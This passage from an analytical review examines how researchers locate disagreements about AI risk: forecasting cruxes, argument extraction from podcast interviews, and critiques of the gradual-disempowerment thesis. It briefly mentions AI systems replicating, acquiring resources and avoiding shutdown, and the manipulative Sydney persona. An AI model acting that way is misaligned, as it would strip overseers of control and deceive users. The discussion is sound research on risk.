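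where each person's rise is the difference between their estimates with and without the event. Here this is (0.222 - 0.315) × 11.1 - (0.222 - 0.15) × 0.024 = -1.0 points. If both gave the event the same chance, p would equal it and the expected change would be zero. On this plain scale, an event can therefore bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is and it would change at least one person's estimate.

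### The highest-scoring cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. The table shows median scores, as shares of the maximum. The last column covers all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and a minus sign means the typical pair's estimates should move further apart.

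| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Information for concerned group | Information for sceptics | Narrowing between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
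| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | -5.34% |
| US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | -7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimate | 2.43% | 0.00% | -10.33% |

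The question about evaluators, together with its ten-minute version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best question came first for only seven. But it would close only about a twentieth of the typical gap. Most of this expected narrowing comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing. Sceptics would raise their median estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found these abilities, but their median probability of that was only 1%.

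A positive answer could come at any time before the deadline at the end of 2030, but a negative one can come only at the deadline, so most of the expected narrowing has to wait until then. The conditions for a positive answer are also strict. Evaluators must find all three abilities, in the real world or in a close simulation of it. An AI agent that escaped from a test environment would not count unless it could also obtain resources and copy itself. Even so, people may dispute the result. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post argued that one version of the criteria is much harder to meet than the rest for models that run on specialised servers, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

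The two groups shared hardly any top questions, except whether people they trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. The typical sceptic's estimate would not move if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, changed their minds, which is why this question drives the groups apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, but raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, so the gap was more likely to grow than to shrink.

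Some popular topics scored close to zero, partly because of how the questions were worded. Many participants did not find 4% growth in the US surprising enough to be informative about AI. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this tendency scored zero, and one concerned participant said such demonstrations are not very difficult to produce.

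### How far to trust the scores

A single question can explain little of the gap when the groups are this far apart. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already averages out to 0.1%. During the study, one sceptic said that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards, then realised from this that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

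Some questions were also better cruxes for individual participants than the medians indicate. If each participant could learn the answer to the question most informative for them, the median gain would be 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because taking each person's highest of 37 scores also picks out careless answers that happen to imply a large change.

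Responses to one question suggest that quick answers can be very unreliable. The question was about two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%, above their usual 25%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%. With more thought, they took the disasters to lower the risk instead of raising it, perhaps because they had time to consider how governments would respond.

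People may also react differently than they expect. The concerned group thought most policy measures would hardly change their estimates, yet several members lowered theirs during the study because of new political attention to AI.

Each group had only eleven people, so chance affects the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants with replacement, as in the bootstrap for crucial links. The 15% growth question and the one about alignment researchers stayed near the top of the concerned group's ranking. For sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, but much of the order further down was due to chance.

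### Disagreements beyond 2030

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked everyone about the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The median probability of AI reaching that level by 2100 was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics.

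The groups were much closer on a broader set of severe outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in median well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| Chance of at least one severe outcome | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

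The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. Over a thousand years, the groups put the chance of a severe outcome at 40% and 30%. So the sceptics also saw risks from AI, but later and in other forms. Their median was 4%, and the concerned group's 2%, for the chance that people misuse AI and leave most of humanity miserable by 2100, for example through worldwide surveillance.

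The question closest to AI-driven disempowerment was when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not consider such a change bad in itself.

To explain the long delay, sceptics said that AI might master most tasks but still need people for a few important ones, that robots might improve more slowly than software, and that powerful AI might be too expensive to use widely or face political limits. Sceptics gave a median 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues name three other major disputes, over how often AI systems would develop goals that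 could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which might not happen, while concerned participants saw survival that way. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 3% when extinction requires all five and 97% when survival does. Sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps and more in past experience, which suggests that the world usually changes slowly. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that concerned people might rely on such arguments because they are predicting a break with precedent, not because they prefer them in general. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the same people show the same preference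 in other debates.

### Events compared with causal links

A crux resembles a crucial link, since both tests measure how much closer people's conclusions would be if they agreed about one thing. The crux test has the practical advantage of needing no map, so feedback loops are no obstacle. It also avoids the problem of agreeing on an average that nobody believes, because it compares two possible outcomes and weights each by its probability.

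But an event can involve several causal links. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that growth of 15% in a year would make a later catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. The concerned group was also divided, as five expected a higher risk and six a lower one. Some participants took such growth as a sign that AI had become very powerful, and others took it as a sign that people had learned to control it. A map could show these as separate links, as with the opposing effects of Antarctic meltwater on the Atlantic circulation.

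The question about evaluators also has this problem. If evaluators found dangerous abilities by 2030, concerned participants could conclude that powerful AI was arriving sooner than expected, that safety tests were working, or that governments would now act. Participants may also have pictured different events. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system that defies a government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic may imagine one that only just meets the criteria. They would then give different answers even if they would react the same way to any particular event.

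A crux measures how news of an event would change people's estimates of the risk, which can differ from how the event would change the risk itself. A strict law on AI might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough for politicians to act. Someone could therefore support the law and still raise their estimate on hearing that it had passed. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took such indirect evidence into account, so their answers don't show whether they thought an event would itself do good or harm.

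Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event at a time. The scores of different cruxes can't be added up, because the events are probably related and two of them may provide much the same evidence. Two events might also change people's minds more together than their separate scores suggest, just as some links matter only together.

Ruth and Tom could combine the two approaches. They disagree about whether voters who see AI taking over jobs will demand stricter rules, so a natural crux is whether a large democracy will pass a law by 2030 that limits the use of AI in paid work. A researcher could ask each of them to estimate the risk of disempowerment if they learned that the law had passed, and again if it had passed for reasons unrelated to voters' reaction to AI. The second estimate would show how much they think the law itself would help. The difference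 between the two would show how much they would infer about voters from its passage.

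## Where opposing arguments about AI part, in podcast interviews

The search for cruxes depended on people willing to debate their opponents for weeks. Many influential people would never join such a study, but they have explained their views on AI in hours-long interviews. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) uses such interviews to find where optimists' and pessimists' arguments diverge. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable.

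### Five types of premise

A causal map contains only claims about what affects what. People also argue from facts, predictions, values and definitions, so Truong and colleagues sort the premises of each argument into five types.

| Type | What the premise states | Example from an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Every technological revolution eliminates some jobs and creates new ones |
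| Forecast | What will happen | AI will make society much richer |
| Causal | What affects what | Automation produces wealth gaps |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Unequal education is a serious harm |
| Definitional | What a term means | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood |

Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. They also added unstated premises that the argument needed to make sense. Two models did each task independently, and a third made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each.

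The models labelled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic about a topic. Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one within each of three debates, on existential risk, jobs, and social relationships (mostly with AI companions). On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions made 9,222 pairs, of which the researchers dropped 40 because both conclusions came from the same person.

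For each pair, the models judged whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs counted as disagreements, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on companionship. On jobs, for example, an optimist might say that robots will spare people dangerous work, and a pessimist that automation will push down truck drivers' wages, and both could be right.

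### Disagreements that depend on others

The models searched each remaining pair for divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same question. One divergence can produce others, so the models also separated root divergences from derivative ones. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root divergence.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, have seven divergences. The models classified three as roots:

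- whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones
- whether countermeasures will emerge, as they have for past technologies, when the first failure may be final

The other four questions supposedly derive from whether progress will be gradual. One of them is whether developers can make AI safe by adding guardrails step by step. A count that didn't separate root questions from derived ones would include the same dispute about the pace of progress five times.

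The dispute about guardrails would probably remain, though. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. He could make this argument even if he accepted that progress will be gradual, so the guardrail dispute seems to be a separate root disagreement.

Roots resemble the crucial links in the merger study, but the root test does not measure how much closer two conclusions would come if the speakers settled a root. It therefore counts a root that decides the whole argument the same as one that barely affects it. A pair can also have several roots, and settling one leaves the others.

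### Correcting for what people talk about

Counting roots by type is not enough to find out what people are most inclined to dispute. If most premises are factual, disputes about facts will be common even if people rarely challenge any particular fact. Truong and colleagues therefore compare each type's share of the roots with its share of all premises. For each pair, the baseline is

baseline for a type = (optimist's premises of that type + pessimist's premises of that type) / all premises of both

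They average this, and the shares of the roots, over all pairs with at least one divergence. For example, the arguments about jobs by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio have 15 premises between them. Six are forecasts, four causal, three evaluative and two factual, so the baseline is 40% for forecasts and 27% for causal premises. Of the pair's four roots, two (50%) are causal and two are evaluative. Causal roots are 23 percentage points above their baseline, and forecasts are 40 points below theirs.

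Across all pairs, the results are as follows, with baselines in brackets.

| Type | Existential risk, % of roots | Jobs, % of roots | Companionship, % of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Factual | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Evaluative | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 29.6 (25.6) |
| Definitional | 4.0 (5.5) | 0.2 (2.5) | 10.4 (4.1) |

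On existential risk and jobs, speakers disagree about causes and forecasts more often than the baseline predicts, and about facts much less often. Nearly half of the root disagreements on jobs are about forecasts. Many optimists expect new jobs to replace lost ones, as they have before, while some pessimists think AI is different because it can also do the new work that requires thinking.

Only in the debate about companionship do people disagree over values and definitions more often than expected. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes an AI companion, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman diverge on three points, all about values. For example, Kuyda says that 80% of conversations with the companion make users feel better immediately. Huberman does not dispute this figure, but he values contact between people more.

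The excess of values and definitions on companionship could be due to chance. The 255 pairs in this debate come from 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, so, like the distances between the Hungarian managers, they are not independent. Under a conventional test that treats them as independent, the excess of definitions is highly significant (p = 0.00007). Truong and colleagues instead resampled the conclusions with the bootstrap and obtained a 95% interval from 1.1 points below the baseline to 16.7 points above it. This interval may still be too narrow, because some speakers contributed more than one conclusion.

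### How much depends on the baseline

The baseline assumes that a fact is as likely to cause a dispute as a forecast. This is questionable because speakers tend to choose facts that nobody will challenge, such as Yampolskiy's premise that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible, and they can't choose equally safe forecasts. Facts may therefore cause fewer disputes than the baseline predicts in any debate, and Truong and colleagues have no debate on another subject, such as nuclear power, for comparison. They point out that their comparisons between the three debates do not depend on the absolute baseline.

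The shortfall of factual disputes also raises the other types' shares, since the shares must add up to 100%. A rough way to remove this effect is to exclude factual roots and factual premises and recalculate the shares from the averages in the table.

| Share without facts | Roots | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, existential risk | 50% | 47% |
| Causal, jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Forecast, existential risk | 32% | 17% |
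| Forecast, jobs | 52% | 29% |

Forecasts are still far above their baseline in both debates, while causal premises are only slightly above theirs on existential risk and slightly below it on jobs. So there is much stronger evidence that people are especially likely to dispute forecasts than that they are especially likely to dispute causes. Causal disputes are still important, since they make up 41% of the remaining roots on jobs.

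Some results also depend on which divergences the models classified as roots. Among all divergences on jobs, causal ones are 4.0 points above the baseline, but the interval runs from 2.5 points below it to 10.8 above. On existential risk, evaluative roots are 5.4 points below the baseline, but evaluative divergences as a whole are only 0.5 points below it, which could easily be chance. This is an exception to Truong and colleagues' statement that the same conclusions hold for all divergences on existential risk as for roots. The claim that people seldom disagree about values on this topic therefore depends on whether the models correctly classified many such disagreements as derivative.

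### Altman and Dalio on who gains from automation

Altman concludes that AI will eliminate, improve and create jobs, leading to a richer society, and that this is no cause for concern. Dalio concludes that the effects of automation are an emergency that requires a serious plan. Both expect many jobs to disappear. The models found four divergences and classified all of them as roots.

| Question | Altman's premise | Dalio's premise | Type |
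|---|---|---|---|
| Will the gains be shared or concentrated? | AI will make society and individuals much richer | Automation produces gaps in wealth and opportunity | Causal |
| Will displacement correct itself? | AI will create new jobs that are hard to imagine today | The harm will persist without deliberate policy (unstated) | Causal |
| Is the transition desirable? | Moving people into better, more creative work is desirable | Polarity, disenfranchisement and unequal education are serious harms (unstated) | Evaluative |
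| Does it require urgent action? | Same as above | Harm to many people requires emergency planning, even if the average person gains (unstated) | Evaluative |

The first two questions matter for AI-driven disempowerment. If the gains go mainly to the owners of AI, other people will have less economic power. If displaced workers do not find new jobs that employers need people to do, they will also lose the influence that came with their old ones. But these questions don't cover the whole issue, because everyone could become much richer, as Altman predicts, and still lose influence if the money comes from governments or companies that no longer depend on them.

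None of the four pairs of premises is contradictory as worded. A society can become richer while its wealth gaps widen, and Dalio says that automation is good on average. AI could create unimaginable new jobs that displaced workers cannot get. Someone can also welcome better jobs and still regard polarity as a serious harm. The contradictions arise only because the models add two assumptions to Altman's premises: that prosperity will be widely shared and that the labour market will correct itself. Someone who sees no cause for concern plausibly holds both, but an interviewer would have to ask Altman whether he expects the wealth gaps to widen.

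Other pairs have the same weakness. The economist Paul Krugman says that robots are not taking all our jobs, while the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee says that software can replace routine office jobs. The models classify this as a factual disagreement about whether large-scale displacement is already happening. But both claims can be true, because software may be capable of replacing a job before any employer uses it that way.

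The type of a root can be uncertain too. Altman's argument contains no causal premises, so each of the two causal roots sets one of his forecasts against one of Dalio's causal claims. If the models had classified these roots as forecasts, the pair would have had two forecast roots and no causal ones. In the December 2025 version of the study, Truong and colleagues also traced the jobs debate primarily to causal premises, but in the revised version forecasts are the most common type.

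It is safer to combine the two types, since confusing a forecast with a causal claim does not affect their total. Together they make up 66% of the roots on existential risk, against a baseline of 39%, and 86% on jobs, against 48%. (Part of this excess again comes from the shortage of factual disputes.)

### Dalio's words and the extracted premises

Three of the four roots rely on premises that the models supplied and Dalio did not state. His words in the transcript of AI Podcast's *Ray Dalio* support those premises fairly well. He says that automation is good for the average but not for everyone, and that it has to be viewed as a "national emergency" and met with a good plan. It takes little interpretation to conclude that he doesn't expect the problem to solve itself.

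The extraction is less exact about how the harms arise. In one extracted premise, automation leads directly to polarity, disenfranchisement and unequal education. But Dalio says automation produces wealth gaps, and he then seems to blame the gaps in wealth, income and opportunity for many of these problems. An economist might accept that automation widens wealth gaps but doubt that wealth gaps cause polarity. The extracted premise would hide which claim the economist disputes, much as collapsing a chain into a single link does in a causal map.

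Dalio was interviewed years before Altman, during Andrew Yang's campaign for the US presidency, and was responding to a question about automation in general. Neither man was answering the other. The four divergences are between their recorded arguments, and either man may since have changed his mind.

Dalio's position has apparently changed little. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected advanced AI and robots to benefit the top 1% to 10% far more than everyone else, and called for a redistribution policy. Altman has become less reassuring. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* summarises an interview in which he described two possible futures. In one, powerful AI is free and makes everyone much wealthier. In the other, its value goes to its owners, and society needs a new way to distribute wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was saying, of a world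 where people struggle to outwork a computer chip, "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

Altman and Dalio might therefore agree today that the gains could become concentrated and that somebody needs a plan, but they could still disagree about the plan. In his interview, Dalio already wanted to secure good education and early childhood development before giving everyone a basic income, and he feared that some parents would spend the money badly. The extracted argument ends at the need for a plan, so it leaves out these views.

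### Who checked the models

To test how well the models extracted arguments, Truong and colleagues had two doctoral students each list the conclusions and premises in 30 of the summaries, then review the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from them. Both students accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found any invented content. This is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments faithfully from the summaries, but models had also written the summaries.

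The later steps had no comparable test, although the researchers, while developing the instructions, read cases where the models differed. The main evidence that these steps are reliable is how often the models agreed. On jobs, all three models agreed on whether two conclusions were compatible in 76% of pairs. The two models that worked independently found the same conflict 69% of the time, and 57% of the time they also located it in exactly the same premises. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same type 83% of the time. But models can also agree because they make the same mistake, as they may have done with Altman's and Dalio's premises.

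The models may share a mistake that would favour the study's main finding. In their December 2025 version, Truong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models diagnosed the sources of conflicts in short written scenarios. The models did this nearly as well as people but attributed too many conflicts to differences in causal beliefs. If the newer models have the same tendency, the shares of causal roots are too high in all three debates. Researchers could check this by having people classify a few hundred pairs without seeing the models' answers.

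Disagreements about values may also be easy to miss in interviews. Guests left 42.5% of the evaluative premises unstated, and the models filled in what each argument needed to be coherent. The models may tend to supply uncontroversial values, such as that the destruction of society is undesirable, and miss a guest's more unusual priorities. Truong and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration on AI risk also attributed the disagreement to causal models and forecasts, though its participants had months to bring up hidden values. That study covered existential risk but not jobs or companionship.

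All the arguments also come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests. The guests are public figures, and some, like Altman, have a company to promote. Truong and colleagues assume only that the guests tried to be coherent, not that they were sincere. That assumption is enough for comparing public arguments, but what a guest actually believes about causes and effects could be quite different from what they said.

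The study compared arguments on three of the 107 interview topics, but two topics it left out are more closely related to disempowerment. One, the concentration of corporate and state power, has 25 optimistic and 101 pessimistic conclusions, or up to 2,525 opposing pairs, more than the debate about jobs has. The other, dependence on AI and the erosion of people's autonomy and skills, has 39 optimistic and 53 pessimistic conclusions, or up to 2,067 pairs. Comparing the arguments on these two topics would probably help more in deciding which causal links to include in a map of disempowerment than comparing those about jobs alone.

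## Three constructed maps of AI-driven disempowerment

A single published argument supplies most of the links for a map of AI-driven disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without any AI system trying to seize power. A version of the argument appeared in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

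Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

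Six concepts cover the main line of the argument:

- AI substitution for labour (A), the extent to which AI does work that people used to do, including mental work in offices, government and the media
- institutions' dependence on people (D), or how badly employers, governments and cultural producers would cope without human work and cooperation
- workers' bargaining power (W)
- state responsiveness (S), or how far governments act on what citizens want
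- culture's responsiveness to people (C), or how far beliefs, customs and media adapt to what is good for people
- human influence (H) over how society develops

In these terms, AI substitution (A) reduces institutions' dependence on people (D). Less dependence weakens workers and makes governments and culture less responsive, which leaves people with less influence. That makes one negative link, from A to D, and six positive ones. Several of these links are disputed in replies from 2025 and 2026.

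### AI substitution and dependence on people

Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economy as people producing things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI may be able to do that work as well.

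They expect competition to drive the change. A firm that insists on close human oversight would lose ground to one that lets AI decide. AI systems can be copied for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely.

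The replies mostly concern how strong this link is and when it takes effect. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of firms that can employ both people and AI. In one case, firms continuously reduce their share of human workers, and in the other, a whole industry switches to AI once it becomes cheaper. An economy could go through both, with unemployment rising gradually and then jumping. A single weight cannot express this change over time. An expert might rate the link -1 for the next five years and -3 for 2050.

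*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. Employers would still need the people on those teams, and might need each of them more than before.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) instead questions whether current AI development will lead to the reliability, consistency and understanding of context that large-scale replacement requires. Someone could share this doubt and still agree that replacing people would end institutions' dependence on them. The disagreement is about how far A will rise. No link in a causal map expresses that forecast, so a researcher has to ask for it separately. In the podcast study, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements on jobs, so leaving them out could hide much of the dispute.

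None of these replies argues that AI substitution makes institutions more dependent on people, but Kulveit and colleagues come close for the early years. They illustrate their argument with a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before AI has taken over all tasks. If wages indicate how much employers need people, the link from A to D is positive at first and negative later.

### Bargaining power without wages

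When employers can replace workers with AI, strikes and unions lose their power, and people who earn less also have less influence as consumers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear but doubts that people will lose their economic power as a result. He points out that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs. Governments could also tax AI income heavily and give the money to people.

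Davidson therefore disputes the strength of the link from W to H. He thinks human influence can come from ownership, which is not one of the six concepts above. He concedes that only a small fraction of people would own most of the capital.

Ownership may offer less protection than this implies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages. Taxing AI and distributing the revenue would make people depend on the state for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the economy then serves people only as long as the government does. Anyone who accepts Davidson's remedy should probably give the link from S to H a higher weight.

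The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that bargaining power protects people even now. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but is safe because societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people either. He expects many competing AIs, widespread human ownership and lasting checks and balances.

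Cowen's example is less reassuring than it looks because a lone worker today lives among employers and governments that need workers in general, even if they don't need him. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society without that general need. They also say no collusion is necessary, since firms and governments each following their own incentives could produce the same result. Whether harm on this scale requires collusion is a causal question that Cowen and Kulveit could put on a shared list.

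### States that no longer need taxpayers

Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating this need as a major reason states became more responsive. AI could weaken that need. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated police and armies could not refuse orders the way human ones sometimes do, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grow. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might struggle to understand them.

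Their main evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services while citizens have little say in government. The mistake matters because a state can respond to people's needs without giving them much say in government. Two experts who rate the link from D to S might therefore have different kinds of responsiveness in mind.

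Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Rich countries that adopt AI may resemble Norway more than Saudi Arabia in this respect. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after people. The revenue could support citizens who have lost their wages, but it would also be the kind of income that frees a government from depending on them. An expert would have to decide which effect is stronger, and a single arrow from AI taxes to human influence would hide that judgement.

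*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal work on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue in the milder version of their scenario, but they fear that the results will have little effect on what governments do. So although the legal work's answer sounds like a flat denial of the link from D to S, evidence that people still vote would not settle the dispute. A researcher would need to know whether policies still change when voters change their minds.

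Davidson largely accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens. He doubts that the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning they did not pursue what these people wanted. He thinks that with truthful AI advisers, a few dozen leaders should see the danger coming and be able to coordinate. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

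Davidson and Kulveit's disagreement thus depends partly on whose influence H measures. They agree on a good deal if H measures the influence of ordinary citizens, but not if a handful of powerful people is enough to count as human influence.

### Culture and the people who carry it

Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited how harmful a culture could become, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems produce and spread among themselves would face no such limit.

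Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, which they say did little actual harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce the same personality in some models from other companies. The case shows that a pattern can spread through AI systems, although much of the spread came from people's fascination with Sydney.

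Davidson calls the point about culture a great one, but expects people to keep control through demand, because AI systems will produce what people want to watch and read as long as people have the money to pay for it. Davidson also expects that people who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who do well. However, as Kulveit and colleagues note, culture also shapes what people want, so demand is not an independent check on what AI produces. The two sides could test this by checking whether people who get much of their news and company from AI come to want different things.

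### Whether people will resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will use their growing wealth to win over governments and public opinion, and that AI will help governments prevent unrest. This is their reply to the objection that people will notice what is happening and stop it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario reinforces the risk, and that they treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between the United States, the European Union and China, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a global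 and permanent loss of influence.

The historical cases are weak evidence that resistance works, since Jedlička himself says the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects many people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance too, so the dispute is more about how strong it is than whether it exists.

Timing is also disputed. Davidson thinks a gradual danger leaves people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that political systems react slowly to changes in work, and that the damage to institutions may already be deep by the time it shows in tax receipts or political anger.

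### What risk modellers say about contested structure

These replies show which links are in dispute, but their authors did not all rate the same list. No study comparing individual experts' causal maps of AI-driven disempowerment has been found so far, though a dedicated search might turn one up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has one flowchart for the gradual loss of control, in which AI spreads, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Because it is a single flowchart, it cannot show who would dispute which step.

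Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. They focus on AI misuse and some forms of loss of control. Job displacement is outside their scope, though they think some of the same methodological questions may arise there.

They write that experts on catastrophic AI risks disagree about both the structure of scenarios and the values of the main parameters. Analysts usually respond by describing several scenarios, without measuring how much each disagreement matters. The workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models. Confidence in an answer grows when models built on different assumptions give similar results, and when the results differ, comparing the models can reveal which structural assumptions matter most.

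More detail does not necessarily make a model better. Five parameters form ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current models leave out these correlations by assuming the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Participants also doubted that complex models are worthwhile when data are scarce. This is a good reason to start a comparison of experts' maps with six concepts instead of sixty.

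### Maps X, Y and Z

The three maps below are invented. Map X follows the main line of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, while Y and Z do not represent any real expert. Every link has a weight of +1 or -1, and 0 means the map's author considered the link and rejected it.

| Link | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → D | -1 | +1 | 0 |
| D → W, D → S, D → C | +1 each | +1 each | 0 |
| A → W, A → S, A → C | 0 | 0 | -1 each |
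| W → H, S → H, C → H | +1 each | +1 each | +1 each |

In Y, AI makes people more valuable to institutions, perhaps because somebody has to direct and check its work. In Z, institutions' dependence on people is irrelevant, and AI weakens workers, governments and culture directly, for instance through surveillance and manipulation.

The structural measures give these results:

| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
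|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 2/60 = 0.03 | 7/60 = 0.12 |
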